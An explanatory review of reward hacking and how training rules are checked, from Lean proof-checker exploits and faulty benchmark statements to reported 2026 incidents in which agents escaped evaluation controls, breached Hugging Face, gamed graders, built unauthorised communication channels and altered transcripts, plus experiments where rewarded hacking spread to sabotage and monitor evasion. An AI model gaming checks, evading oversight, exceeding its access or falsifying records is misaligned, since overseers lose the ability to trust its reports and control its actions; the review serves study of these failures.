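Adding tactic rewards to the outcome reward raised scores by 0 to 1.3 percentage points. On miniF2F, which has 244 test problems, 1.3 points is about three problems. In another run, the researchers gave sound and faulty tactics in failed proofs the same penalty, and STP-Lean still solved 58.7% of miniF2F. More than half of the gain therefore didn't depend on telling good steps from bad ones. That part may have come from the extra weight on the first token of each tactic. On ProofNet, equal penalties did worse than outcome rewards alone.

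The search was also limited in practice, because Lean had 15 seconds to check each proof and a valid proof that took longer earned nothing. A limit of 5 seconds gave the worst results, while 10 or 15 seconds sometimes worked better than 30. Kim and Yun think the shorter limits encouraged concise proofs.

### How DeepSeek-Prover-V2 got credit for invalid proofs

In 2025, Lean users discovered that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had claimed credit for proofs that the kernel had never checked. The fault involved `sorry`, a placeholder that fills any gap in a proof. Lean normally warns when a theorem uses it. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, explain how the warning disappeared in Lean 4.9.0:

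1. The model used `apply?`, a tactic that searches for a useful theorem. It left a placeholder in the proof without logging an error.
2. The model also converted ordinary numbers through Lean's theory of infinite sizes. This caused a mismatch in universe levels, which rank types to prevent logical paradoxes.
3. The mismatch made the front end stop before it added the theorem to Lean's record of proved theorems, and before it printed the usual warning.

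Lean reported no errors, so the proof looked correct. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted at least three such proofs, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. The miniF2F theorem, that *n* non-negative numbers with a product of 1 have a sum of at least *n*, is true, but the model had not proved it. Rute expected DeepSeek's miniF2F score to fall by only one problem, although the smaller version of the model seemed to use the trick often.

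The kernel did not accept an invalid proof here. DeepSeek apparently relied on an interface that reports errors and treated the absence of errors as success. That check works like a forbidden list whose entries are Lean's error messages. Requiring the kernel to have accepted the intended theorem would have restored the permitted list.

Rute reviewed the checks DeepSeek could have used. Compiling the files would not have caught the fault. Listing the theorem's axioms in Lean would have caught it, but only because Lean would have reported that the theorem didn't exist. Rechecking all the saved theorems with lean4checker, a separate tool, would have missed it because the invalid theorem was never saved. Comparing the submission with the original list of theorems would have caught it. Lean 4.20.0 fixed the fault itself.

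### What each check excludes

Lean's guide to validating proofs now groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and describes a series of increasingly strict checks. The table also includes SafeVerify, an independent tool.

| Check | What it excludes | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling without errors | Unfinished steps in the theorem, ordinary tactic bugs | Unfinished theorems that the proof relies on, extra axioms |
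| Listing the axioms | Placeholders anywhere in the argument, extra axioms | Theorems added without the kernel's approval, altered statements |
| Replay with lean4checker | Theorems that bypassed the kernel | Extra axioms, missing theorems, altered statements |
| SafeVerify | Extra axioms, missing theorems, altered statements, theorems in the submitted file that bypassed the kernel | Faults in imported files, a wrong original statement |
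| Comparator | The same faults, plus attacks on the checking process | A wrong original statement, a bug shared by every kernel used |

An altered statement may look unchanged on the screen. In an example from *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025), one line redefines addition of natural numbers as multiplication, and the next proves that 1 + 0 = 0, which is now true because 1 × 0 = 0. The proof compiles, uses no extra axioms and passes a replay. Only a comparison with a statement written elsewhere reveals that the plus sign has changed its meaning.

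SafeVerify makes this comparison using two compiled files. The target file contains the original statements with placeholders for the proofs, which the submission must fill in. SafeVerify replays both files through the kernel. It then checks that every item in the target appears in the submission with the same name, kind and formal statement, and that definitions haven't changed unless the target left them open. Finally, it rejects any proof that uses an axiom other than the three standard ones.

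Comparator does much the same, but it builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox and checks the exported result outside it. It can also use a second kernel, written independently in another programming language. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say Comparator doesn't address the `apply?` fault. That seems too pessimistic, because if Lean never saved the theorem, Comparator would have nothing to match against the original statement.

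Stricter checks take longer. In the discussion that Rute started, Chris Bailey argued that a full replay of large projects isn't suitable for a training loop. In GasStationManager's discussion, Rute suggested using a fast checker during training and running more rigorous checks occasionally and on all final results. This would catch invalid proofs before publication, but by then training might already have rewarded the exploit many times.

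GasStationManager, who wrote SafeVerify, proposed adding statements known to be false to the training problems. If the model "proves" one, the checker must be faulty. These statements provide outside information about the detector's errors, which the training record alone can't. But Rute pointed out that a language model may not attempt a blatantly false statement, and GasStationManager worried that discarding the models that get caught could favour models that avoid these statements.

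### The eleven proofs that trusted the compiler

*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) audited 635 published miniF2F proofs, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B. None contained a placeholder, and all passed when the researchers allowed axioms that trust Lean's compiler. Without those axioms, eleven failed, all from Kimina.

The eleven proofs used `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a statement by running compiled code. The kernel accepts the result without checking it, so the proof also depends on the compiler, which is much larger than the kernel. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, known faults in compiled code have allowed proofs of false statements. The eleven proofs may still be correct. GasStationManager had also found eleven such proofs among Kimina's published solutions in 2025, and in one of them the compiled code only computed the size of a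 small set.

A strict list of axioms rejects 5.6% of the Kimina proofs, some or all of which may be sound. Since version 4.29.0, Lean has created a separate axiom for each compiled calculation, so an auditor can see which unchecked calculations a proof relies on and decide whether to allow them.

DeepSeek's perfect result is surprising because Rute had reported in 2025 that one of its miniF2F proofs was invalid. DeepSeek may have replaced that proof before the audit. Yang and colleagues also tried to audit Goedel-Prover-V2, but its "released proofs" were only the problem statements with placeholders.

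### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

The kernel checks the formal statement, which may differ from the intended problem. To estimate how often this happens, Yang and colleagues used a language model that compares the meanings of texts. It flagged 15.2% of the DeepSeek items from the miniF2F test set. That is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate based on expert labels, but the model and the experts may have flagged different statements.

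One problem in the FormalMath benchmark asks for a proof that every number of the form a² + 1 also has the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. For example, a = 1 and b = 1 both give 2. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, where subtraction gives 0 whenever the result would be negative. With b = 1, the second formula now gives 0 + 5 = 5, and no value of b gives 2. The translation has made a true statement false, so a prover can earn reward on it only by exploiting a fault in the checker.

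Other mistakes make a problem trivial. A statement in CombiBench described an infinite repeating word and assumed that it had no period shorter than N. The condition accidentally included a period of 0, which every word has. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and since anything follows from a contradiction, a prover could earn full reward without doing any of the intended mathematics.

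Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 published versions of five benchmarks, with 10,318 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 findings. This total isn't an error rate, because many findings are only warnings, such as for a division without a guard against zero, and the same problem can appear in several versions. Lean certified a serious fault, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions, for 398 findings. About half of the 398 seem to come from ProverBench, where the checks flagged 199 uses of an axiom or placeholder.

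These faults can raise or lower a prover's score. After the researchers corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove, one prover solved three of them and another solved two, where neither had solved any before. Correcting statements that were too weak lowered scores on ProofNet. Weak statements also affect new research. Harmonic's system Aristotle solved an easier version of one of Paul Erdős's problems than he had intended, and nobody noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

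Translation seems hardest to trust when a model turns problems written in ordinary language into Lean by itself. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examined 314 statements that a system had translated and proved. About 74% were true and not trivial, but only about 43% captured the original problem. For a problem with the answer 129, one proved statement was only that some number greater than 125 equals 129. The 43% is a rough estimate, because one person checked 45 examples.

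Textbook theorems may be easier to translate. In *M2F* (2026), people compared every theorem to be proved with its source and found nothing to correct. The study used people for this check because AI reviewers can make the same mistakes as the models that wrote the statements.

The same problem arises when mathematicians or AI systems translate whole research papers into Lean. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) explains that a collection of Lean files can compile even though a paper's main theorem still depends on a placeholder or the formal version proves something weaker. Listing the axioms reveals the placeholder, but someone has to compare the paper with the Lean code to find the weaker statement.

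### Why few tasks have such a checker

Lean works well as a source of reward because the theorem statement defines success exactly and the proof contains everything needed to check it. In GasStationManager's discussion, Rute acknowledged that most things in the world can't be formally verified. For instance, nobody has an exact definition of a sympathetic refusal, so no kernel could check whether a refusal is sympathetic.

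Software comes closer, because a designer can sometimes state precisely what a program should do. A sorting program should return a list in ascending order that contains the same items as the original. If the designer forgets the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the statement. For most larger programs, nobody has written a complete statement of what the program should do.

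A proof about a program can also leave out properties that its users take for granted. In the discussion about a better checker, Niels Voss considered an assignment to write a function that takes a number and returns a larger prime. In Lean, a student could satisfy the formal requirement with a function that runs forever. SafeVerify therefore rejects functions marked as possibly running forever, but a function that eventually finishes may still be too slow to use. The computer also runs compiled code, which may behave differently from the definitions the kernel checked.

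Machine-checked proofs are harder to apply to tasks that depend on facts about the world. A proof could show that a treatment recommendation follows from a list of assumptions about the patient, but a doctor would still have to examine the patient to find out whether the assumptions were true.

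## Frontier training runs in 2026 and the evidence left for auditors

The largest AI developers train agents on tasks that no proof checker could grade, such as repairing software, completing spreadsheets and finding security flaws. Each agent has a computer and often hours to work, so its designers can't foresee most of the methods it could use. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a method nobody had planned for and broke into another company's systems.

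### What OpenAI's agents were looking for

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models got around the controls that kept them off the internet during ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

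In its longer technical report, OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, which they inferred Hugging Face might hold. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, emphasise the scoring program more. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task, and that they then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheated answers. Both accounts describe agents pursuing a score in ways unrelated to the skill being measured.

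For an evaluator, that makes the score meaningless even if the answers are right. The US standards institute NIST (2025) points out that an evaluation with unintended solutions may not measure what its designers think it does. It may also penalise models that follow the intended rules more closely.

OpenAI had restricted the agents' internet access, but they found an indirect route that depended on flaws nobody at the company knew about, so a list of forbidden methods could not have named it. A broader entry such as "obtains the answer from elsewhere" would have covered it, but only if a detector had recognised what the agents were doing.

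Many of the tasks may also have had no honest solution. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, but these make up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join in. OpenAI values persistence because long projects need it, but on a task with no honest solution, all the extra effort goes into methods the designer didn't intend.

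### How training had rewarded such methods

OpenAI traced some of this behaviour back to reinforcement learning. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original program. It found a way to access the original, copied it and earned the reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface didn't let it set one. It gave itself more control over the computer than it was meant to have, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that both cheating and this kind of probing had become more common during runs that contributed to the incident.

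The message board had a similar history. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes this training led agents to improvise their own channels. In May, for example, an agent left a note on a shared system asking whether any other agent had a file it was missing. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level in the training run that OpenAI examined, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

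Rewarding an approved method can also teach a model to use unapproved methods that resemble it. Under a strict list of permitted methods, agents would have earned no reward for using the improvised channels, but OpenAI was not using such a list here. It rewarded agents for collaborating where that helped and did not stop them from collaborating by other means.

OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. Such patches extend the list of forbidden methods, but the claim can't cover hacks that OpenAI hasn't observed. The company says it doesn't simply ban shortcuts because users often want an intelligent agent to find hidden efficiencies, which makes it hard to distinguish a clever method from a cheat during training. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) concludes that more capable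 models hack in more sophisticated ways. If so, patches for last year's hacks will cover a shrinking share of the hacks a new model can carry out.

### What rewarded hacking does to the rest of a model's behaviour

In the examples so far, a trick missing from the list of forbidden methods has led only to a bad program or an unearned point. Two experiments at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suggest that such tricks can cause wider harm.

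In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or through extra training documents, and then trained it on real coding environments where the cheats worked. Once the model was cheating successfully in more than 2% of episodes, all six kinds of bad behaviour they measured got worse, although the training rewarded none of them. When asked to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, the trained model tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

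In a comparison run on the same environments, a penalty discouraged hacking, and the other bad behaviour did not increase. Inoculation prompting also prevented most of the spread from hacking to other bad behaviour. The documents about cheating did not make the model worse by themselves, so the rewarded hacking seems to have caused the spread.

In the second experiment, Qi and colleagues trained a larger model on 80 of Anthropic's production environments (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, August 2026). Models had already hacked some of these environments in real training runs, and reviewers had found the rest hackable. In simulated tests, the resulting model attacked computer systems without authorisation, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model also gave advice on making bioweapons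 when a grader would reward such advice. In the cybersecurity simulations, it behaved worse than the same model before this training and worse than several of Anthropic's public models.

The effect stayed mostly within graded tasks. The model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, or when no bad behaviour would earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. In the earlier experiment the model did sabotage research, but the two experiments used different models, environments and tests, so it is hard to say what caused the difference.

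Both experiments were deliberately extreme. Every environment in the second was hackable, whereas Anthropic flagged a little over 10% of its production environments in a review that spring, and some of those were broken rather than hackable. In these tests, another language model simulated the results of the agent's actions, which may have affected the agent's behavior.

Still, the results weaken the case for listing forbidden methods rather than permitted ones. If rewarding one unlisted trick also makes a model more willing to look for others, each trick that a forbidden list misses does more harm than it seems to. An auditor who only talked to Qi and colleagues' model, or who gave it tasks without a visible score, could also have concluded that nothing was wrong.

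In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its released models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. It later acknowledged that its pre-release audits "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. Anthropic has since added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a misconfigured security exercise that a model can't solve without leaving the permitted scope. The auditor doesn't need to predict the hack in such a test, because any apparent success shows that the model broke the rules.

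### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates run from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates.

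The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has a similar benchmark called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported some of its results in October, giving a single figure each for Gemini and Grok without naming a version.

| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Gemini | 8.0% (4 Neon), 18.6% (4 Hydrogen), 62.8% (3.8 Flash) | 75% |
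| Grok | 50.9% (4.7) | 78% |

Claude cheated far less than Grok on both benchmarks, which is some reason to trust the ranking. The rates depend heavily on the tasks, since Claude Opus 5.5 cheated almost three times as often on CheatBench as on the other benchmark.

An average over 25 scenarios can also hide a serious weakness. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4%, about the same as Claude Opus 5.5's. An auditor would need the results for each scenario to check for this.

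The prompt and the surrounding software can change the rate even more. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers use, instead of the lighter setup for research models. A rate measured on the released product is therefore weak evidence of how the same model behaves in the developer's own training runs.

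A low rate also doesn't mean that further training is safe. Qwen3-4B learned to hack on LeetCode problems even though its starting rate was about a ninth of the lowest in Gray Swan's table. The two figures come from very different tests, but reinforcement learning can clearly build on behaviour rarer than any Gray Swan reported.

Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps control of the findings, although it also does private work for AI developers. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, which makes the results more credible but harder for outsiders to check.

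### Private reasoning as evidence

Current models usually write out a long chain of reasoning before they act or answer. Users seldom see all of it, but developers can. This reasoning is among the most useful evidence about a model's methods because it may show what the model is trying to do. The reasoning of OpenAI's models contained highly explicit descriptions of attempts to deceive the automated graders, and the company used it to trace how cheating had changed over past training runs.

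OpenAI says its automated graders do not see a model's private reasoning during training. This is because Baker and colleagues (2025) found that a model penalised for its thoughts about cheating can learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. Anthropic avoids training on private reasoning out of the same concern.

This separation can fail by accident. In spring 2026, Anthropic discovered that several configuration errors had caused a fraction of its runs to train on private reasoning, and it has since added technical safeguards. An auditor therefore needs to see which text the graders received in the run that produced the model, and can't rely on the developer's stated policy.

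A developer can keep the reasoning away from graders and still monitor it. Since the incident, OpenAI has extended its monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its frontier models. The monitors check the reasoning and the actions, and alert staff who can stop a run. Monitoring puts less pressure on the reasoning than a penalty would, because an alarm doesn't lower the score of the rollout that triggered it. Some pressure remains if a developer keeps whichever version of a model raises the fewest alarms. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses in training to avoid rewarding models for evading it, apparently because of a related worry.

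OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved its methods, which makes this case easier to catch than a new one.

An alarm also helps only if someone acts on it. On June 27, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity, and staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the message board. The on-call team advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Anthropic had a similar problem with its training environments, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. An auditor who measures only the detector's accuracy will therefore overestimate the protection.

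The record of a run may be unreliable. OpenAI reports that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to make a cheated answer look honest. It says none of the attempts it observed to manipulate their tool-use records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, however, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Both statements could be true if the models put false material into their transcripts while a separate log of their actions stayed intact, but a reader who had only the transcript would still be misled.

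A congressional letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, also asks for evidence other than transcripts. In one transcript, Claude Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then concluded that it was in a simulation. The transcript records what the model wrote before it acted, but it can't settle whether the model believed that conclusion. Records that the model can't write to, such as network traffic, can at least establish what it did.

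### Rewarding an honest report of the method

A designer can also ask the model how it got its result. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, December 2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second message, called a confession, after its main answer. In the confession, the model must say whether it followed its instructions and admit any shortcuts.

The two messages receive separate rewards. A grader scores the main answer in the usual way and the confession only for honesty. Admitting to a hack doesn't reduce the reward for the task, so the model gains no task reward by hiding it.

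This rule neither forbids nor prescribes any method, so it keeps all the learning from outcomes but also the reward for hacking. In the LeetCode task, for example, a rigged program with a confession would still earn far more than an honest failure. The developer would have to use the confessions in some other way, such as to find and repair the flaw in the environment.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, OpenAI found that the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. The total includes cases where the model behaved well, so the figure doesn't show how much of its misbehaviour the model failed to confess. That share would be 44% if the model misbehaved in 10% of cases, but only about 9% if it misbehaved in half of them. An auditor therefore also needs to know how often the model misbehaves to judge how far to trust a confession that reports no misbehaviour.

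Confessions are also limited by how well the grader can judge their honesty. Where it can't detect a hack, a false denial may earn as much reward as a true one. OpenAI argues that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent lie. That is reasonable when the model knows it took a shortcut, but a model that has misunderstood its instructions can sincerely report that it followed them.

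Rewards for honesty can be hacked too. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that an early version of Claude Mythos was exploiting such a reward by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. A confession that lists every conceivable fault would include the real ones but be useless to an auditor, so she should also measure how often models confess to things they didn't do.

### Approved environments instead of approved methods

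Anthropic's model had been writing notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks that never mentioned one. In February, Anthropic responded by discarding three days of training and restarting from an earlier version of the model. It also changed the environments that had led to the behaviour.

By April, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It froze all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt its review process. Each environment and its reward must now meet an agreed specification, and every repaired environment needs a new certificate before it can be used in another run. The environments Anthropic flagged had faults ranging from hackable rewards to tasks that didn't work.

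These rules amount to a list of permitted environments. Within an approved environment, the model can still use any method that earns reward, so it still learns from outcomes. A designer can list every environment in a training run, because her company built or bought them, but not every method an agent might invent. The drawback is mostly delay, since good environments have to wait for review.

A certificate's reliability depends on the review behind it. Anthropic says some flawed environments go undetected and reviewers wrongly clear others, and it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. An auditor could estimate the error rate by giving reviewers some environments with known flaws and counting how many they approve. The auditor could then make a claim about the environments, for instance that fewer than 2% of those in a run were hackable, but not about how the model solved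 any particular task.

In its August 31 post, Anthropic said it had also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and that some remained paused pending manual review. In cybersecurity evaluations, it now blocks attempts to escape the test environment as they happen, ends the task and alerts a person. It asks outside evaluators to confirm that every task is solvable and to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". A model that is told it has no access and then finds a connection may conclude that the internet it sees is simulated.

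Both companies have also moved towards permitted lists for network access. OpenAI is restricting outgoing connections from its research systems to a small set of approved destinations, and Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. The Hugging Face incident showed that an approved destination can still have a flaw that gives access to other destinations. OpenAI is therefore adding a second, independent layer of controls.

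OpenAI mostly plans to extend its existing approach to rewards. It will apply reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour to more of its training and make those models more sensitive. It will also set severity thresholds to determine whether staff contain a problem at once, correct it during the run or leave it until the next run. An auditor could check OpenAI's actions against these thresholds, provided that OpenAI records each case and how it responded.

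A developer could combine all this evidence in a safety case, a written argument that an activity is acceptably safe under stated conditions. Nuclear plant operators have long had to produce them. A safety case for a training run would need the error rate of the environment reviews, proof that graders did not receive private reasoning, and a record of every alarm and how staff responded. It would have to cover the run as well as the finished model, because OpenAI's agents caused harm during internal testing of a prototype that the company never meant to release.

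Outsiders currently see little of this. METR proposed that companies log such cases systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Independent researchers would then investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the company's investigation, to find out how the behaviour arose from training.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI by three people. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. But the first post on the message board dates from May 12, during a training run. The public still depends mainly on OpenAI's account of how training came to reward these methods.

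## When each kind of rule costs less and guarantees more

The table compares the eight cases by what the designers listed, how they checked it and what resulted. Where researchers measured lost learning, the table gives it relative to similar training without the rule.

| Case | What is listed | What happens to unlisted methods | Who or what checks | Learning lost | What an auditor may conclude |
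|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test tampering | Forbidden: gaming the tests | They earn full reward | AI judge or probe | None with an exact detector, often most of the gain with a judge or probe | The detector flagged few accepted programs |
| Average-cost limits | Forbidden: unsafe states or harmful content | They add no cost | Simulator or learned cost model | 70–76% of reward in Safety Gym, none visible in Safe RLHF | Average cost stayed under a limit on tasks like those in training |
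| Refusals | Required and forbidden features of a reply | Extra content counts against a refusal, but not against other replies | AI grader | Almost none | An estimated rate of unsafe replies |
| GPU kernels | Forbidden: PyTorch functions. Later, required: a custom kernel that runs | They pass the ban, but fail the requirement if no kernel runs | Word search, later a record of launches | Unmeasured for the ban. The launch check improved results | A custom kernel ran in every accepted program |
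| Mathematical steps | Permitted: steps a competent reader would accept | They lose credit | People or a trained grader | Little in small studies, though some runs collapsed | The grader approved the written steps |
| Overseer approval | Permitted: steps the overseer expects to help | They get little approval | Person, model or formula | Plans the overseer can't see the point of, amount unmeasured | What the overseer thought of each step before seeing later results |
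| Formal proofs | Permitted: the kernel's rules and three axioms | The checker rejects them | Small proof-checking program | Very little | Every accepted formal statement follows from the axioms |
| Frontier runs in 2026 | Forbidden: known hacks. Permitted: certified environments | Unknown hacks earn reward, new environments wait for review | AI monitors and human reviewers | Delays and discarded training, effect on ability unpublished | Error rates and alarms for a run, mostly on the developer's word |

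Designers chose each rule to suit the task, and nobody trained the same model on the same task with a list of forbidden methods and then a list of permitted ones, using equally good detectors. So the table is only tentative evidence of what caused the differences.

How much an auditor can claim seems to depend more on the checker than on whether the list permits or forbids methods. Formal proofs and mathematical step grading both use permitted lists, but only exact checking, as in formal proofs, supports a claim about every accepted result. Permitted lists do make exact checks easier to build, because the program only has to recognise a few known things, while a detector enforcing a ban on cheating has to recognise every disguise the model might come up with. In Khalifa and colleagues' puzzle task, only one line was supposed to change, so a file comparison could have caught every hack.

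Learned detectors also tend to fail together. In three runs where Wong and colleagues trained models against one AI judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%. The estimates are rough, and the researchers think weak judges or poor prompts may be partly responsible. Still, a second AI judge may be less independent of the first than an auditor expects.

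Probes failed differently. The models first wrote hacks that the probe already misjudged, and later their internal activations changed so that the probe gave the same text lower scores. Dropping flagged rollouts prevented this change, but some hacking continued. Across the experiments, giving the detector more influence on the reward meant that fewer runs ended in hacking but that the models learned to evade the probes more, so a designer can't fix a poor detector just by giving it more weight.

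How much learning is lost under a list of permitted methods depends largely on how much freedom each entry leaves. Lean's permitted steps are small enough to combine into almost any argument, and a certified environment leaves the method entirely open. An entry that requires steps to match one reference solution leaves very little freedom. But a model may comply only minimally with a broad entry, as the GPU models did with a single trivial kernel.

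Both kinds of rule work better when the model can already do the task properly. When it can't, easier problems or some imitation training may help more than switching from one kind of rule to the other.

The weaker guarantee of average-cost limits is partly a choice. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* limits only the average cost, on the grounds that limiting the cost of every response would make training brittle.

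### When improving the reward can make things worse

A designer usually trains on a proxy, a reward that stands in for what she really wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a policy can improve on the proxy while getting worse on the true reward. They call two rewards hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that:

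J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals of the two rewards, so the definition requires one pair of policies that the rewards rank in opposite order.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom isn't hackable if the robot can only clean each room or leave it, because the missing kitchen is worth no more than either room the proxy includes.

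Hardly any proxy reward is unhackable once policies can mix actions freely. Suppose the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that action probabilities can all vary a little in any direction. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are then hackable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The result still holds if the designer considers only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

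Test tampering shows why mixing matters. Suppose an honest attempt always works, the proxy reward is 1 for passing the tests, and the true reward is 1 for a working program.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always solve honestly | 1 | 1 |
| Always tamper | 1 | 0 |
| Always give up | 0 | 0 |
| Solve 60% of the time, otherwise give up | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Tamper 70% of the time, otherwise give up | 0.7 | 0 |

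If the model could follow only the first three policies, the proxy would not be hackable, because it never ranks a worse one of them strictly above a better one. Adding the last two policies makes it hackable. If the environment blocks tampering, the two rewards are equal for every remaining policy. A gate with a perfect detector has the same effect, but it changes the proxy rather than the set of policies. If the detector is imperfect, the model can still mix its actions freely, so the theorem also applies to the new proxy.

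Skalse and colleagues prove that, for finite sets of policies, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to it and does not give all policies the same value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition that the policies must not all lie on one line when plotted by how often each takes each action in each state.

A suitable proxy exists, but the designer's own proxy may not be suitable. If honest attempts worked only half the time, always tampering would get more proxy reward than always trying honestly, and the proxy would be hackable even with only the first three policies. An unhackable proxy can also give good and bad policies the same reward. In the table, always tampering gets as much proxy reward as always solving honestly, so training could settle on either.

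The theorems assume a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. They also treat a reward as hackable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order, even if training would never find those policies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this standard clearly too restrictive. Skalse and colleagues largely accept this, and point out that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. The theorems are a good reason not to rely on a cleverly worded reward alone, but they don't estimate how often hacking will occur.

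*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory to simulators, where one policy may look better than another in simulation but be worse in reality. Even when the set of policies is finite, a suitable imperfect simulator may not exist. This matters for shields because they depend on a model of the environment.

### Rules that no ordinary reward can express

A designer may know exactly which policies she accepts and still be unable to write a reward that favours them. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that for some sets of acceptable policies, no reward that depends on the current state and action but not on earlier steps makes those policies optimal.

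For example, suppose a model writes a program with tool A or tool B, then checks it with A or B. The designer wants an independent check, so she accepts only policies that use different tools for the two steps. Let w be the reward for writing with a given tool and c the reward for checking with it. Whatever values she chooses:

(w_A + c_B) + (w_B + c_A) = (w_A + c_A) + (w_B + c_B)

The left side adds up the rewards of the two acceptable policies, and the right side adds up those of the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy earns 10, the unacceptable ones earn 20 between them, so at least one of them earns 10 or more. She therefore can't make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones.

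Abel and colleagues give an abstract version with two states and two actions, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) calls the entailment case. They also describe an agent on a grid that may move in any direction but must always move in the same one.

In language-model training, the grader often scores the whole rollout, so it can reward the right combinations of the two tools. The problem remains when a requirement covers several rollouts. For example, a company might want all its reports to use the same units, either metric or imperial. If the grader scores one report at a time, the same arithmetic applies, and the all-metric and all-imperial policies can't both earn more than the policies that mix units.

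*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes exactly what an ordinary reward can express when policies may choose actions at random. A set of policies is the full set of best policies for some reward if and only if it consists of all the policies that keep to a list of allowed actions in each state. The reward can be 0 for an allowed action and −1 for any other. An ordinary reward can therefore express any permitted list that includes at least one action for every state. It can also express the matching forbidden list, because the designer knows all the actions and can derive either list from the other.

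A single reward can't make a particular mix of methods, such as playing rock, paper and scissors equally often, the only best policy. The designer can get around some of these limits by using several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several rewards together can describe any set of deterministic policies. In the tool example, she could count uses of A and B separately and allow at most one use of each.

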